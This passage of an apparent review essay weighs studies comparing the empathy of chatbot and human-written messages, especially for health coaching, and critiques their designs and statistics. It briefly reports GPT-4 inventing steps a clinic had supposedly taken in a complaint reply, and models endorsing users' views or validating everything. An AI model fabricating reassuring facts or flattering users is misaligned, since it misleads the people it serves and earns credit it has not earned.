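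Yong and colleagues suggest that a good reply has a minimum length, beyond which more words add little. Two studies of chatbots fit this. In *EmPO* (2024), human replies averaged 65 characters, about one short sentence, and an untuned model's averaged 152. The researchers found that human raters were biased towards longer replies at these lengths, so they added a version of the model that averaged 75 characters. In *SENSE-7* (2025), a study of 695 conversations with chatbots running on models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, replies averaged 1,369 characters, and length had no significant effect on users' ratings of empathy. The correlation between length and empathy scores in the sleep study by Ong and colleagues may come mostly from the shortest replies.

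Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) ran the cleanest test of whether length explains the machine's advantage, in *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*. They had GPT-4 answer 50 questions from ten advice columns, without asking it to be empathetic. In the first survey, its answers averaged 281 words, compared with 142 for the columnists, and most of the 404 participants judged GPT-4's answers more empathetic. For a second survey, the team told GPT-4 to keep each answer within the length of the columnist's, which brought its average down to 143 words. The 401 new participants still judged its answers more empathetic, more helpful and better overall. Length inflates some of the gaps, mainly those where the human writer sent only a few lines, but it can't account for the whole pattern.

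### Human replies written in haste or for another purpose

Howe and colleagues chose columnists because they wanted human writers who were trying to be empathetic. The forum doctors' replies in Ayers and colleagues' study averaged only 52 words. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, forum doctors' replies seemed more hurried to coders than a chatbot's and contained less validation and less praise for seeking help.

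Some short replies are also good practice. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, physicians often began with a series of questions, presumably to take a history, while the chatbots usually listed possible explanations straight away. A rater who reads only the first reply sees no comfort or answer in the physician's questions, although they may be what the patient needs.

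This matters even more for coaching, because a coach trained in motivational interviewing may answer a long message with one question or one reflection. "Evenings leave you exhausted" may be a good reply to the client who used to swim, but it would look thin to a rater comparing it with 200 warm words from a model. A comparison that takes human messages out of their conversations can penalise coaches for using their method.

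People recruited to write replies for a study may not try hard. Muthukumar (2025), in *Empathy AI in healthcare*, paid healthcare professionals modest sums through a crowdsourcing site to respond to nine scenarios. They finished in 8 to 15 minutes, or less than two minutes a reply. Raters gave their replies an average of 2.6 out of 5 for compassion, compared with 4.1 for both GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude. Raters also tended to score longer replies higher, so much of this gap may come from the professionals' haste.

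Professionals may also be less practised in writing than in speaking. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) reports that people who described themselves as more empathic did not write more empathic messages, and it treats feeling empathy and expressing it as separate skills. A coach who is very good on the telephone may therefore write messages that convey little empathy. This does not make a comparison unfair if clients would get their coaching by text, since writing is then part of the job, but a low score for a coach's messages is poor evidence about the same coach's calls.

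Finally, human writers at work have to keep to the facts. In the sample exchange that Yong and colleagues print, GPT-4 assures a patient that the clinic manager has counselled a rude member of staff and will monitor her closely. The model made this up, since its prompt contained only the complaint and instructions about role and length. The officer's reply reported much the same steps, presumably because the hospital had taken them. Raters couldn't check either account, so GPT-4 could earn credit for steps it had invented.

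### Prompts that ask for warmth

Huang, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages*, show how much the instructions can matter in coaching itself. This is a different team from the Huang and colleagues who tested prompts for GPT-4o. They worked with 87 adults in a year-long weight-loss trial and took five scenarios from earlier participants' records. Two scenarios showed a week of weight loss, two showed a week of weight gain and one showed a week with no change. One experienced coach wrote a message of at most five sentences for each scenario, and GPT-3.5 did the same from similar instructions and the same data. The researchers did not tell participants that GPT-3.5 had written half of the messages. Participants imagined that the data were their own, read the two messages for each scenario in random order, and rated how helpful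 each one was from 1 to 5.

In the first phase, the coach's messages scored higher than GPT-3.5's (d = 0.55). Participants gave 89% of the coach's messages a score of 3 or higher, compared with 66% of GPT-3.5's. In their feedback, participants described GPT-3.5's messages as negative, impersonal and too focused on data. The team then rewrote the prompt to ask for "a very encouraging and empathetic message with touches of humor", but didn't change the coach's messages. In the second phase, the coach's lead fell to d = 0.15, and the share of GPT-3.5's messages with a score of 3 or higher rose to 82%.

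The abstract describes the messages in the second phase as having "matched" the coach's, but the team's own test found that the coach was still significantly ahead (p = 0.037). The tests for both phases also treated five pairs of ratings from one person as if they had come from five people. A paired t-test has degrees of freedom equal to the number of pairs minus one, and the paper reports 234 for the first phase (47 people times five scenarios, minus one) and 199 for the second (40 people times five, minus one). Someone who dislikes GPT-3.5's tone in one message will probably dislike it in the next, so five ratings from one person carry less information than one rating each from five people.

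The usual correction divides t by the square root of 1 + 4ρ, where ρ is the correlation between one person's preferences in different scenarios. Huang and colleagues do not report ρ, but even a very small correlation would change the second phase's result. Its t was 2.10, and significance with 40 people requires about 2.02, so a correlation of 0.02 would be enough to make the result non-significant. With a correlation of 0.1, t falls to about 1.77 and p rises to about 0.08. The first phase's t was 8.41. Even if each person's preference had been identical in all five scenarios, it would fall only to 3.76, which is still highly significant for 47 people.

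The second phase shows a small lead for the coach that could be due to chance. This doesn't establish a match either, because the team hadn't said in advance how small a gap would count as one. The two values of d equal t divided by the square root of the number of pairs, so they measure the gap against the spread of the differences within pairs. Most of the effect sizes in the medical studies measure it against the spread of the scores, so the two kinds aren't directly comparable.

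The few changes to the prompt probably caused most of the improvement. Different people rated the two phases and, judging by the group sizes, the first group was one month into the programme and the second had reached the end. But both groups gave the coach's unchanged messages about the same scores (p = 0.59), so the second group wasn't simply more generous. Between the phases, the ratings of GPT-3.5's messages rose by d = 0.48 (this time measured in the ordinary way), which is more than half of the average lead that Howcroft and colleagues found for chatbots over health professionals.

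Whether it was fair to revise only the prompt depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the aim is to find out who writes better, both sides should get the same instructions and the same chance to revise. The coach never got the participants' feedback or a request for humour, while the team chose some of GPT-3.5's messages from several outputs. The terms were close to equal only in the first phase, which the coach won. But if the aim is to find out what clients would receive from a working service, using the best available prompt is reasonable, because a developer writes it once while a coach has to find the right tone for every client. Even then, a fair comparison would let the coach learn from the feedback, as coaches do in training.

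Participants described the coach's messages as curious and respectful of their competence, which suggests that such training could preserve these qualities. After a week of weight gain, the coach asked whether the client would be willing to cut down on anything high in calories, and gave examples. GPT-3.5 told the client to resolve to track calories every day "no matter what". In a later informal test, the team found GPT-4's messages more collaborative.

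### One coach standing for all coaches

The coach in the weight-loss study was a co-author who had led weight-loss groups for years, and may have written better messages than most coaches would. In the study by Lee and colleagues, one research assistant wrote all the human replies, and may have written worse ones than a professional would. A comparison with a single writer can therefore favour either the model or the human, and adding raters doesn't correct this bias.

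Suppose coaches' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 points on a five-point scale. If a study uses one coach, this variation alone makes its estimate for coaches in general uncertain by about 0.6 points either way. With 20 coaches, the uncertainty falls to about 0.13 points. The weight-loss study is limited in the same way because it has only five scenarios.

### Different raters for each side

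The dietitian study found a far larger gap. For *Evaluation of AI-generated versus registered dietitian-authored nutrition responses* (2026), Ayres, Nadery and Henfridsson randomly drew 100 questions from 247 they had collected from eight websites where dietitians answer the public. In September 2024 they pasted each one into a new GPT-4o session without further instructions. Practising dietitians then rated both sets of answers without knowing where they came from. GPT-4o averaged 4.62 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 3.21 for the dietitians on the websites. For quality, which included clinical accuracy, the averages were 4.48 and 2.56.

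The standard deviations for empathy were 0.37 and 0.62, which combine to about 0.51. Dividing the gap of 1.41 points by 0.51 gives a d of about 2.8, larger than any gap in Howcroft and colleagues' table. But 0.37 is too small to be the standard deviation of single ratings. Raters could give only whole numbers, and whole numbers that average 4.62 have a standard deviation of at least 0.49, which occurs when 62% are fives and 38% are fours. The reported standard deviations must therefore describe averages, almost certainly the average of four ratings for each of the 100 answers. Averaging removes much of the disagreement among raters, which makes d larger. If most of the variation in single ratings were random noise, for example, their standard deviation would be about twice as large and d would be about 1.4.

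The allocation of raters is a more serious weakness. Four of the eight dietitians rated only GPT-4o's answers, and the other four rated only the human ones. If the second group happened to be stricter, the human answers would score lower even if they were just as good. Nobody rated both sets, so strictness can't be separated from quality. The p-value, below 0.001, reflects the number of answers but not how much one group of four dietitians might differ from another. Adding more questions wouldn't solve this, because the same two groups would still be rating separate sets of answers.

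Whether a stricter second group could explain the 1.41-point gap in empathy depends on how much dietitians' personal averages vary. If their standard deviation is 0.5 points, two random groups of four would differ by more than 0.7 points about one time in 20, even if they read identical answers, and a gap of 1.41 would be very unlikely. If the standard deviation is a full point, a gap that large would turn up about one time in 20. GPT-4o's lead in empathy is therefore probably real, but nobody can say how much of it comes from the answers rather than the raters. Ayres and colleagues split the raters because scoring 100 answers took about two hours and the raters were unpaid. Each dietitian could have rated 50 answers from each side in the same time, which would have removed the problem.

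The choice of human text also affects this comparison. Ayres and colleagues point out that the dietitians wrote for public websites, under time pressure and without expecting an evaluation. They warn against reading the low scores as a lack of expertise. Only 3% of the human answers averaged 4 or more for quality, which is a low share for licensed professionals. Hasty answers or strict raters could explain this.

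But supporters of parity can also draw on this study, because two of the usual explanations for GPT-4o's higher empathy scores fail in it. The prompt didn't ask GPT-4o for warmth, and length doesn't explain the gap either. GPT-4o's answers averaged 265 words and the dietitians' 241, a difference well within chance, though the dietitians' median was only about 187. Even among the 25 longest human answers, all over 300 words, only 20% scored 4 or more for empathy, compared with 97% of all GPT-4o's answers.

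### What happens when human writers get a better chance

Several teams have recruited professionals who knew what they were writing for. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025) had 13 mental health professionals respond to scenarios from couple therapy. The professionals knew they were competing with GPT-4 and had a month to write. Their peers voted for the best replies, and the researchers picked the best of GPT-4's. For any given scenario, each of the 830 raters saw only one side's reply. On a scale from 5 to 35, they gave GPT-4 an average of 27.7 and the therapists 26.1, a gap of about a third of a point on each seven-point question. Hatch and colleagues report this as d = 1.63, which is hard to believe because it would require a standard deviation of only about one point.

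Even this comparison wasn't entirely equal. GPT-4's replies were 1.9 times as long, and its prompt defined empathy and the other qualities to aim for in terms that closely matched the raters' questions. When the team scored the texts by machine and adjusted for length and types of words, GPT-4's lead in empathy shrank from d = 0.75 to d = 0.25. With only 36 texts, the interval around the adjusted figure runs from −0.73 to 1.18, so it is compatible with no lead or a very large one.

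In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) compared GPT-4's replies first with those of the best five of ten recruited writers, then with those of five trained crisis-line volunteers. Each rater scored both human and GPT-4 replies, and the team used all of GPT-4's outputs. Raters still scored GPT-4 higher than both groups. However, the volunteers were trained for telephone calls, and the main analyses did not control for the length of replies.

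In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), people with a background in psychology also scored lower than three models, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 (d = 0.37 to 0.45). They answered 101 posts from people seeking support. One reason for the gap may be that models follow a template that readers like. That would be a real advantage in a single message, rather than a result of how the researchers set up the comparison.

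Two studies from August 2026 gave human writers the fairest conditions so far. *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026) examined written feedback in an online programme of cognitive behavioural therapy, which resembles text-based coaching. Four therapists and Llama 3.1 answered messages from fictitious patients, using the same programme summary and target length. The therapists could spend up to 30 minutes on each message and typically took 18, while the model's first output was always used. The replies were about the same length, and 54 clinicians rated the therapists' and the model's replies to five of the messages. Overall quality was almost identical (4.00 for the model and 3.96 for the therapists, d = 0.06). The model scored higher on empathy (d = 0.42), although some clinicians found its replies generic and at times excessively empathetic.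 The therapists had written in Danish, and the translation into English may have put them at a disadvantage.

Kokita, Haruna and colleagues (2026), in *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, tested GPT-5 on questions about end-of-life care. Intensive-care doctors with more than ten years' experience wrote their answers for the study, with instructions to be empathetic, and GPT-5 received a similar instruction. A colleague randomly assigned the doctors to write unaided or revise GPT-5's drafts. All 45 raters scored every text. The doctors' unaided answers were longer than GPT-5's, but adjusting for length barely changed the results. In the main analysis, GPT-5 and the unaided doctors did not differ significantly in empathy. In a second analysis, healthcare professionals rated GPT-5's answers slightly lower for medical validity.

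The table shows the model's lead on empathy or compassion in five studies that used a five-point scale.

| Study | Model | Human text | Model's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muthukumar | GPT-3.5 and Claude | Under two minutes a reply | 1.5 |
| Ayres and colleagues | GPT-4o | Existing answers on public websites, scored by separate raters | 1.41 |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues | GPT-4 | Written for the study by crisis-line volunteers | 0.61 |
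| Lamm and colleagues | Llama 3.1 | Same instructions and target length as the model | 0.23 |
| Kokita and colleagues | GPT-5 | Written for the study, with instructions to be empathetic | 0.12 (professional raters), 0.22 (lay raters) |

The models' lead is largest where the human writers had little time or were writing for another purpose, and smallest where both worked under similar conditions. The studies also differ in subject, raters and model, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But weak models can't explain the small leads at the bottom of the table, because one of them belongs to GPT-5, the newest model listed. The objection therefore holds against the claim that models are far more empathic writers than professionals.

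The objection weakens the claim of parity much less. Human writers didn't outscore the models on empathy in any of these five studies. For the professional raters in Kokita and colleagues' study, the 95% interval for GPT-5's lead runs from 0.00 to 0.24 points, which would count as equivalence under a margin of 0.3. However, that interval is based on a handful of doctors and three scenarios, and the analysis didn't allow for differences between writers. The doctors who revised GPT-5's drafts scored about a point higher for empathy than either GPT-5 or the unaided doctors, so GPT-5 alone was well short of the best that raters could recognise. A second doctor revising a colleague's draft might have achieved the same, but the study didn't test this.

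### How to design a fair comparison of messages

No published comparison of coaching messages has combined all of these remedies, but doing so would not be difficult. Researchers could draw 100 client messages at random from a real programme, with the notes and earlier messages that a coach would normally see. Twenty coaches would each answer five of them, and the LLM coach would answer all 100.

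The coaches and the model would work from the same brief. It would state the purpose of the message, the range of acceptable lengths and the qualities that raters will score, and say that a question or a reflection can be a complete answer. The coaches would know about the contest and be paid properly for their time. If the developers adjust their prompt after a pilot, the coaches would see the same feedback and could adjust their approach too. The researchers would publish the prompt, use the model's first output for every message, and check both sides' replies for invented facts before anyone rates them.

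Forty raters could then each score 50 replies, 25 from the coaches and 25 from the model, in random order and without names, giving each of the 200 replies ten ratings. Because every rater scores both sides equally often, a strict rater lowers both averages by about the same amount. The analysis would use a mixed model, a regression that accounts for similarities among ratings by the same person, replies by the same coach and answers to the same client. Howe and colleagues made a similar correction when they noticed that several participants had judged the same question. The researchers would set the equivalence margin in advance. They could also report scores adjusted for length, but the unadjusted scores should come first, because choosing how much to write is part of writing a good message.

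It would also help to include messages that coaches had sent these clients in their everyday work. Comparing those with the messages written for the study would show how much haste and heavy caseloads reduce the quality of what coaches write. If the model's messages were better than the everyday ones but only as good as the careful ones, its advantage would be mainly that it doesn't run short of time, and a programme could get some of the same benefit by giving each coach fewer clients.

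## The objection that empathy depends on a human source

Some critics would reject even a fair comparison of messages, because they think messages are the wrong thing to compare. In their view, "that sounds exhausting" comforts a client because someone listened to her and cared enough to reply. Blinded raters don't know whether a person wrote the message, so a model could be rated higher in every comparison and still not give the client what she wanted from a coach.

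The objection combines a philosophical claim with a psychological prediction. The claim is that sympathetic words from something that can't care are empty, whatever the reader believes about them. The prediction is that people will benefit less from the same words if they know a machine is replying. Experiments can test the prediction but not the philosophical claim.

### Why a human source might matter

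The best-known statement of this view is *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Her argument centres on emotional effort, which a language model does not make. As her fellow researcher Joshua Wenger explains in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), a person who empathises devotes emotional resources to someone else, which signals to the recipient that they matter.

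Perry has since developed this into a theory of what empathy is for. In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), she proposes that genuine empathy changes what people expect from a relationship, including how close it is and how committed the other person will be. A conference abstract, *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026), calls empathy a "costly signal", meaning one that people believe because it takes effort to send. Suppose a coach remembers a client's bad shoulder and asks about it. He has given her attention that he could have given someone else, so she can reasonably expect him to ask again next month. She could infer much less from a question that took no effort to produce.

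Psychologists often divide empathy into cognitive empathy (understanding what someone feels), emotional or affective empathy (sharing the feeling) and motivational empathy (wanting to help). In *Your chatbot friend is only pretending to like you*, published in Nautilus, Perry accepts that chatbots can express cognitive and motivational empathy but denies that they can offer emotional empathy, because sharing someone's pain takes experience of life. In *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (2021), Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather make a similar argument about medical and nursing care, holding that the obstacle is one of principle and that better engineering won't remove it. All four later signed a letter with other researchers, *Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?* (2024).

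Perry's theory fits a friend better than a coach, because the client or her insurer pays for the coach's attention, which makes it weaker evidence that she matters to him personally. If empathy is valuable for what it predicts, a program that checks in every Monday is also predictable. But the program can't choose her over another use of its time, as a person can. Clients may want a coach to make that choice, or they may want it only from friends and family.

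### The case for judging empathy by its effects

Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *In praise of empathic AI*, ask whether a machine's expressions of empathy help the people who receive them, leaving aside whether the machine can be empathic. They point out that people tire of empathising, avoid doing it for strangers and favour their own group. In their own trials, ChatGPT did none of these things. They also cite research showing that people disclose more to virtual agents because they worry less about being judged. A client who has started smoking again might therefore admit it to an LLM coach sooner than to a human one.

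The evidence for ChatGPT's even-handedness is thin, since it comes from informal trials. Inzlicht and colleagues also warn that tireless sympathy from a machine could make ordinary human sympathy seem inadequate, and that people might stop making the effort to empathise themselves. They add that a model that validates everything could encourage harmful or self-indulgent behaviour. This is a particular problem in coaching, where a client who has skipped every walk this month may need more than reassurance.

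They also make honesty a condition of their defence. They call it "unethical for technologies to rely on human naivete" and say that users deserve to know when sympathy comes from a source without real emotions. Their defence therefore covers only machine empathy that helps people who know it comes from a machine. Blinded ratings can't show whether it helps them, so both sides of the dispute need experiments in which people know, or think they know, who is replying.

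*Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026) compares empathic AI to a placebo and suggests that even clear benefits might not justify using it. It also likens the models' high ratings to the wisdom of crowds, in which a group's combined judgement is better than that of most individuals. A model trained on the writing of millions of people may produce a better reply than one person would. The client would still get the better reply even if this explained the models' high ratings.

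A middle view is that machines should complement human coaches. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) argues that disputes about "true" empathy confuse developers and users, and that different uses need different combinations of empathic abilities. A reminder to go for a walk needs far fewer of these abilities than a conversation with someone whose husband has just died. In Penn State's interview, Wenger suggests that AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available.

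Models can also help people express empathy themselves. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, 968 people practised comforting a model that played someone in trouble. Of those who received personalised feedback from an LLM, 21.6% improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 2.9% of those who received none. The feedback also reduced unsolicited advice, a habit that coaches have to unlearn when they train in motivational interviewing. The participants weren't coaches, but a coaching service could use the same method to train its staff.

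### Experiments that change only the label

*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) was an early test of this objection. Participants described a difficult situation and received a reply from either a person or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. The researchers told them, sometimes falsely, that a human or an AI had written it. Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. When the labels were true, these two effects roughly cancelled out, and Ovsyannikova and colleagues report that the two sources tied.

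Rubin, Li and colleagues, including Perry, isolated the effect of the label in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) by having a model write every reply. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people rated the replies as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when they thought a human had written them. The result held for different models, reply lengths and delays. The effect was mainly due to replies that emphasised shared feeling and care, as Perry's theory would predict.

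In the first of these studies, 725 people described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and read a reply by GPT-4 that was labelled as human or AI. The human label raised empathy ratings by d = 0.34, according to Zhao's *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (2025), a project for a Stanford course. At that effect size, a randomly chosen reply with the human label scores higher than one with the AI label about 60% of the time. Zhao repeated the study with 272 people and replies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found a slightly larger effect, d = 0.47.

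These experiments support a moderate form of the psychological prediction. In Zhao's replication, all the readers saw replies written by a machine. Those who believed a person was replying gave an average score of 9.2 out of 10, and those who believed a machine was replying gave 8.5. The second score should have been very low if empathic words counted only when a person had written them.

The penalty also applies to health advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) (not the Reis and colleagues who studied medication instructions) showed people four exchanges, one of them about quitting smoking. GPT-3.5 had drafted the replies and a physician had edited them. The 1,050 participants in the first study rated the replies as less empathic (d = 0.27) and less reliable (d = 0.28) when the label named an AI instead of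 a physician, but equally easy to understand. In a second study with 1,230 people in the UK, the AI label also made participants less willing to follow the advice, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. However, 18.5% of them saved a link to the supposed AI service, almost the same as the 19.3% who saved the link to the physicians' service.

Both studies used a third label, which attributed replies to a physician working with AI, and participants marked these down about as much as replies attributed to AI alone. Rubin and colleagues found that the more people suspected an AI had helped with a supposedly human reply, the less empathic it seemed to them. These results are a problem for the view that models should work alongside coaches. A coach who revises a model's draft may send a better message, but the client may value it less if she learns that a model helped write it.

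*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) reports the smallest penalties for an AI label. The study used 100 pieces of advice for a friend facing a break-up, half by people and half by GPT-4. In the first experiment, 641 readers rated GPT-4's advice higher than the human advice for quality (d = 0.41), cognitive empathy (0.50) and motivational empathy (0.34), but not for emotional empathy. The label made no significant difference. Nearly a third of the original participants had failed to recall their instructions, so the team excluded them and made the label more prominent in a second experiment with 500 readers. This time, the AI label lowered ratings of quality (d = 0.26) and emotional empathy (0.21).

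In the first experiment, Festor and colleagues measured quality and the three kinds of empathy separately for human and GPT-4 texts, which gives eight comparisons between the human and AI labels. The AI label had the lower average in all eight, so the experiment doesn't show that the label had no effect. For quality, the p-value was 0.038, which fell short of significance only because the team had set a strict threshold of 0.01. Both experiments are better read as showing a small penalty for the AI label than no penalty. The team's choice of texts may also have reduced the penalty, because they used those that earlier readers had found most human.

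| Study | Who gave the ratings | Writer of the text | Loss in empathy from the AI label (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reis and colleagues, first study | 1,050 readers of other people's health questions | GPT-3.5, edited by a physician | 0.27 |
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | 725 people who had described their own experience | GPT-4 | 0.34 |
| Zhao | 272 people who had described their own experience | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 |
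| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | 641 readers of advice to a friend | GPT-4 and people | About 0.1 for emotional empathy, not significant |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | 500 readers of advice to a friend | GPT-4 and people | 0.21 for emotional empathy |

The penalty is larger in the two studies where people received replies to their own experiences. Third-party readers may care less about who wrote the replies. In the study by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, such readers still preferred GPT-4's replies to human ones after learning who had written them. This pattern rests on only a few studies, but coaching clients are more like the recipients than the third-party readers.

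### What people choose

Label experiments assign people a source, although clients usually choose their own. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose. In the first three studies, people imagined themselves in a series of situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. For each situation, they chose a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", then read and rated a reply from it. The labels were always true, and GPT-4o wrote the AI replies in the first two studies.

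In the fourth study, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose a source for a reply to each. They later received replies to up to two of the situations, written by GPT-4o or by another online participant, depending on their choice.

| Study | Participants | Writers of the human replies | Human chosen | AI's lead in ratings (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
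| 2 | 196 | Research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 | Highly rated writers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 | Online participants, answering real situations | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The last column shows overall quality in the first study and empathy in the others. People rated the AI replies higher in all four studies but chose human replies more often. Dividing each test's t by the square root of the number of participants gives effect sizes of 0.44, 0.65, 0.71 and 0.32 for the preference for human replies. The effect sizes are fairly large for a mild preference because it was widely shared. In the fourth study, 48% of participants mostly chose human replies, 26% mostly chose AI replies and 26% split their choices evenly.

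Participants rated only the replies they had chosen, so the ratings may favor the AI if people picked it for situations where they expected it to do well. Curiosity may also have led some people to try both decks, which would make the preference for humans look weaker than it is. Rubin and colleagues also found a preference for humans, and BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* reports that some of their participants would wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get an immediate one from a chatbot.

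Wenger and colleagues also tested Perry's idea about effort. Participants found replies more empathic when they thought more effort had gone into them, and this link was generally stronger for human replies, which supports Perry. But they thought more effort had gone into the AI replies than the human ones, although a model makes no emotional effort. They may have answered as if the AI were a person, or taken a long and careful reply as a sign of effort. Either way, a human coach can't rely on clients to notice effort that doesn't show in the message.

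All the human writers in these studies were strangers to the people they answered. The preference for a human might be stronger if the human were a health coach who had spoken to the client every few weeks for six months. It might also be weaker if the alternative were an LLM coach the client had used for just as long. Price matters too, because participants could have either source for free, while many people who consider an LLM coach can't afford a human one.

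### Coaching presence

A machine might lack what coaches call coaching presence, which is full attention and responsiveness to the client from moment to moment, including comfort with silence and uncertainty. Nam and Choi (2026), in *Coaching presence as the foundation for the working alliance in AI coaching*, looked for this quality in workplace coaching. Fifteen human resources leaders at South Korean IT companies each had one 40-minute session with an AI coach on Hupo, a Singapore platform that supports speech and text. Five had no experience of coaching, five had taken coaching courses, and five were certified coaches. The researchers interviewed all of them before and after the session, in early 2025.

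Participants liked the AI coach's speed and the clear goals it produced, but didn't feel that the goals were their own. One certified coach got plenty of good advice but had no motivation to act on it, because it seemed as if someone else had organised it and handed it over. A participant new to coaching said, "It didn't feel like having a coach there." Participants with coaching experience noticed the problem early, while novices at first valued the efficiency.

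A better system might fix some of these complaints, such as the stiff voice, the responses that treated each remark in isolation and the need for participants to drive the conversation themselves. Other complaints, such as having no sense that someone was with them, may persist however well the system talks. The study can't separate the two kinds, because participants knew throughout that the coach was an AI and several had doubted its capacity for empathy before they tried it. The study also had no session with a human coach for comparison, and its first author, a certified coach, acknowledges that this background probably influenced the focus on presence. The interviews are useful for identifying what clients may miss, but they can't show how often clients miss it or how much of the problem comes from knowing that the coach is an AI.

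### What clients know about their coach

Clients of a commercial LLM coach normally know that it is an AI, because the product's name and advertising usually make this obvious. The law increasingly requires disclosure too. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that users are informed they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious.

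American states have narrower and more varied rules. Maine prohibits businesses from using a chatbot in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless they clearly disclose that it isn't. New York and California have disclosure rules for companion chatbots, which may or may not cover a health coach, depending on how it works and the kind of relationship it maintains with the user. California also requires clinics and doctors' offices to put a disclaimer on AI-generated messages about a patient's health. Messages that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed are exempt, so a patient could receive one without being told that a model drafted it.

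Clients who know their coach is an LLM will probably rate it lower than blinded raters do. In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, one group saw no label, as in a blinded study. On every measure, their average ratings were within 0.07 points of those from readers who saw the human label. Readers seem to treat unlabelled text much as if a person had written it, so a blinded score for an LLM coach is closer to what clients would give if they believed the coach was human.

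Knowing the source matters most when the chatbot's lead is small. Howcroft and colleagues found a pooled lead of 0.87 standard deviations for chatbots, which would still be clear if knowing the source lowered their ratings by 0.34. But in the study by Lamm and colleagues, where therapists and the model worked under similar conditions, the model led on empathy by only 0.42. The same reduction would leave a lead of 0.08, which few clients would notice. This calculation is only a rough guide because the studies measured their effects in different ways, but in the study by Yin and colleagues, knowing the source did reduce a modest advantage to near parity.

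When people knew the true source, they still rated AI replies as highly as human ones or slightly higher, so the objection is weaker against the claim that LLM coaches match human coaches than against the claim that they are better. The stronger evidence for the objection is that people tended to choose a human when they could. This matters because a coaching service has to attract clients before they can judge its messages.

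### Whether the label effect is shrinking

People might mind the label less as they get used to AI. Inzlicht and colleagues cite evidence that good experiences with AI make people more open to its advice. Wakslak, who co-wrote the 2024 study, acknowledged that the effects might change (quoted in Labroots, 2024). Festor and colleagues suggest that a real change in attitudes could explain why they found so little bias.

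The published results don't yet show a decline. Zhao's replication comes closest to a repeated measurement, and its effect was larger than the original study's (0.47 compared with 0.34). With 272 participants, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.7, so the true effect could have grown, shrunk a little or stayed the same. The participants were also much older, with a median age of 46.5 compared with a mean of 28.4 in the original study. The small effects that Festor and colleagues found could come from their bystander design or their choice of human-sounding texts rather than from a change in attitudes.

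Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to influence choice much either. In a Penn State interview, Daryl Cameron reports that frequent users of AI were no more willing than others to choose empathy from it. The July 2026 review *AI-Generated Empathy* still describes a penalty for the AI label and a preference for human empathy. Most of the studies used models from 2023 to 2025, but newer models wouldn't necessarily reduce a penalty that depends on what people believe about the source.

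Unlike Rubin and colleagues, Zhao found no significant penalty when people suspected that a human had used AI to help write a reply, and wonders whether people now find such help more acceptable. Zhao's replication was small enough to have missed the effect. If such help has become more acceptable, clients may accept a coach who writes with a model's help before they are as comfortable with a model alone.

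## Who rates the responses and whether raters agree

Scores depend on who gives them as well as on the label, because different kinds of raters respond to different features of a reply. Most studies so far used clinicians or members of the public who imagined themselves as clients, and a few used actual clients or a language model.

### What each kind of rater notices

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, showed the same replies to lay readers, clinically trained raters and LLMs. They had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice, once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The team scored how far each reply soothed the person, offered another way to see the situation, or endorsed the person's own view of what had gone wrong and who was to blame. Compared with its replies without a role,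 GPT-5.6 endorsed more and reframed less as a friend, and did the opposite as a therapist.

The difference had little effect on lay readers' ratings. Ninety-four adults each read one post with its three replies, and rated the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). The ratings were equivalent within the half-point margin the team had set in advance. The readers also looked for specific behaviours, and by majority vote they identified only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had marked.

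Suppose a coaching client says there is no point in cooking healthy meals because her family would never eat them. A reply that agrees with her sounds supportive, and a lay reader may score it highly. A coach trained in motivational interviewing would recognize her statement as sustain talk, an argument against change, and see that the reply had strengthened it.

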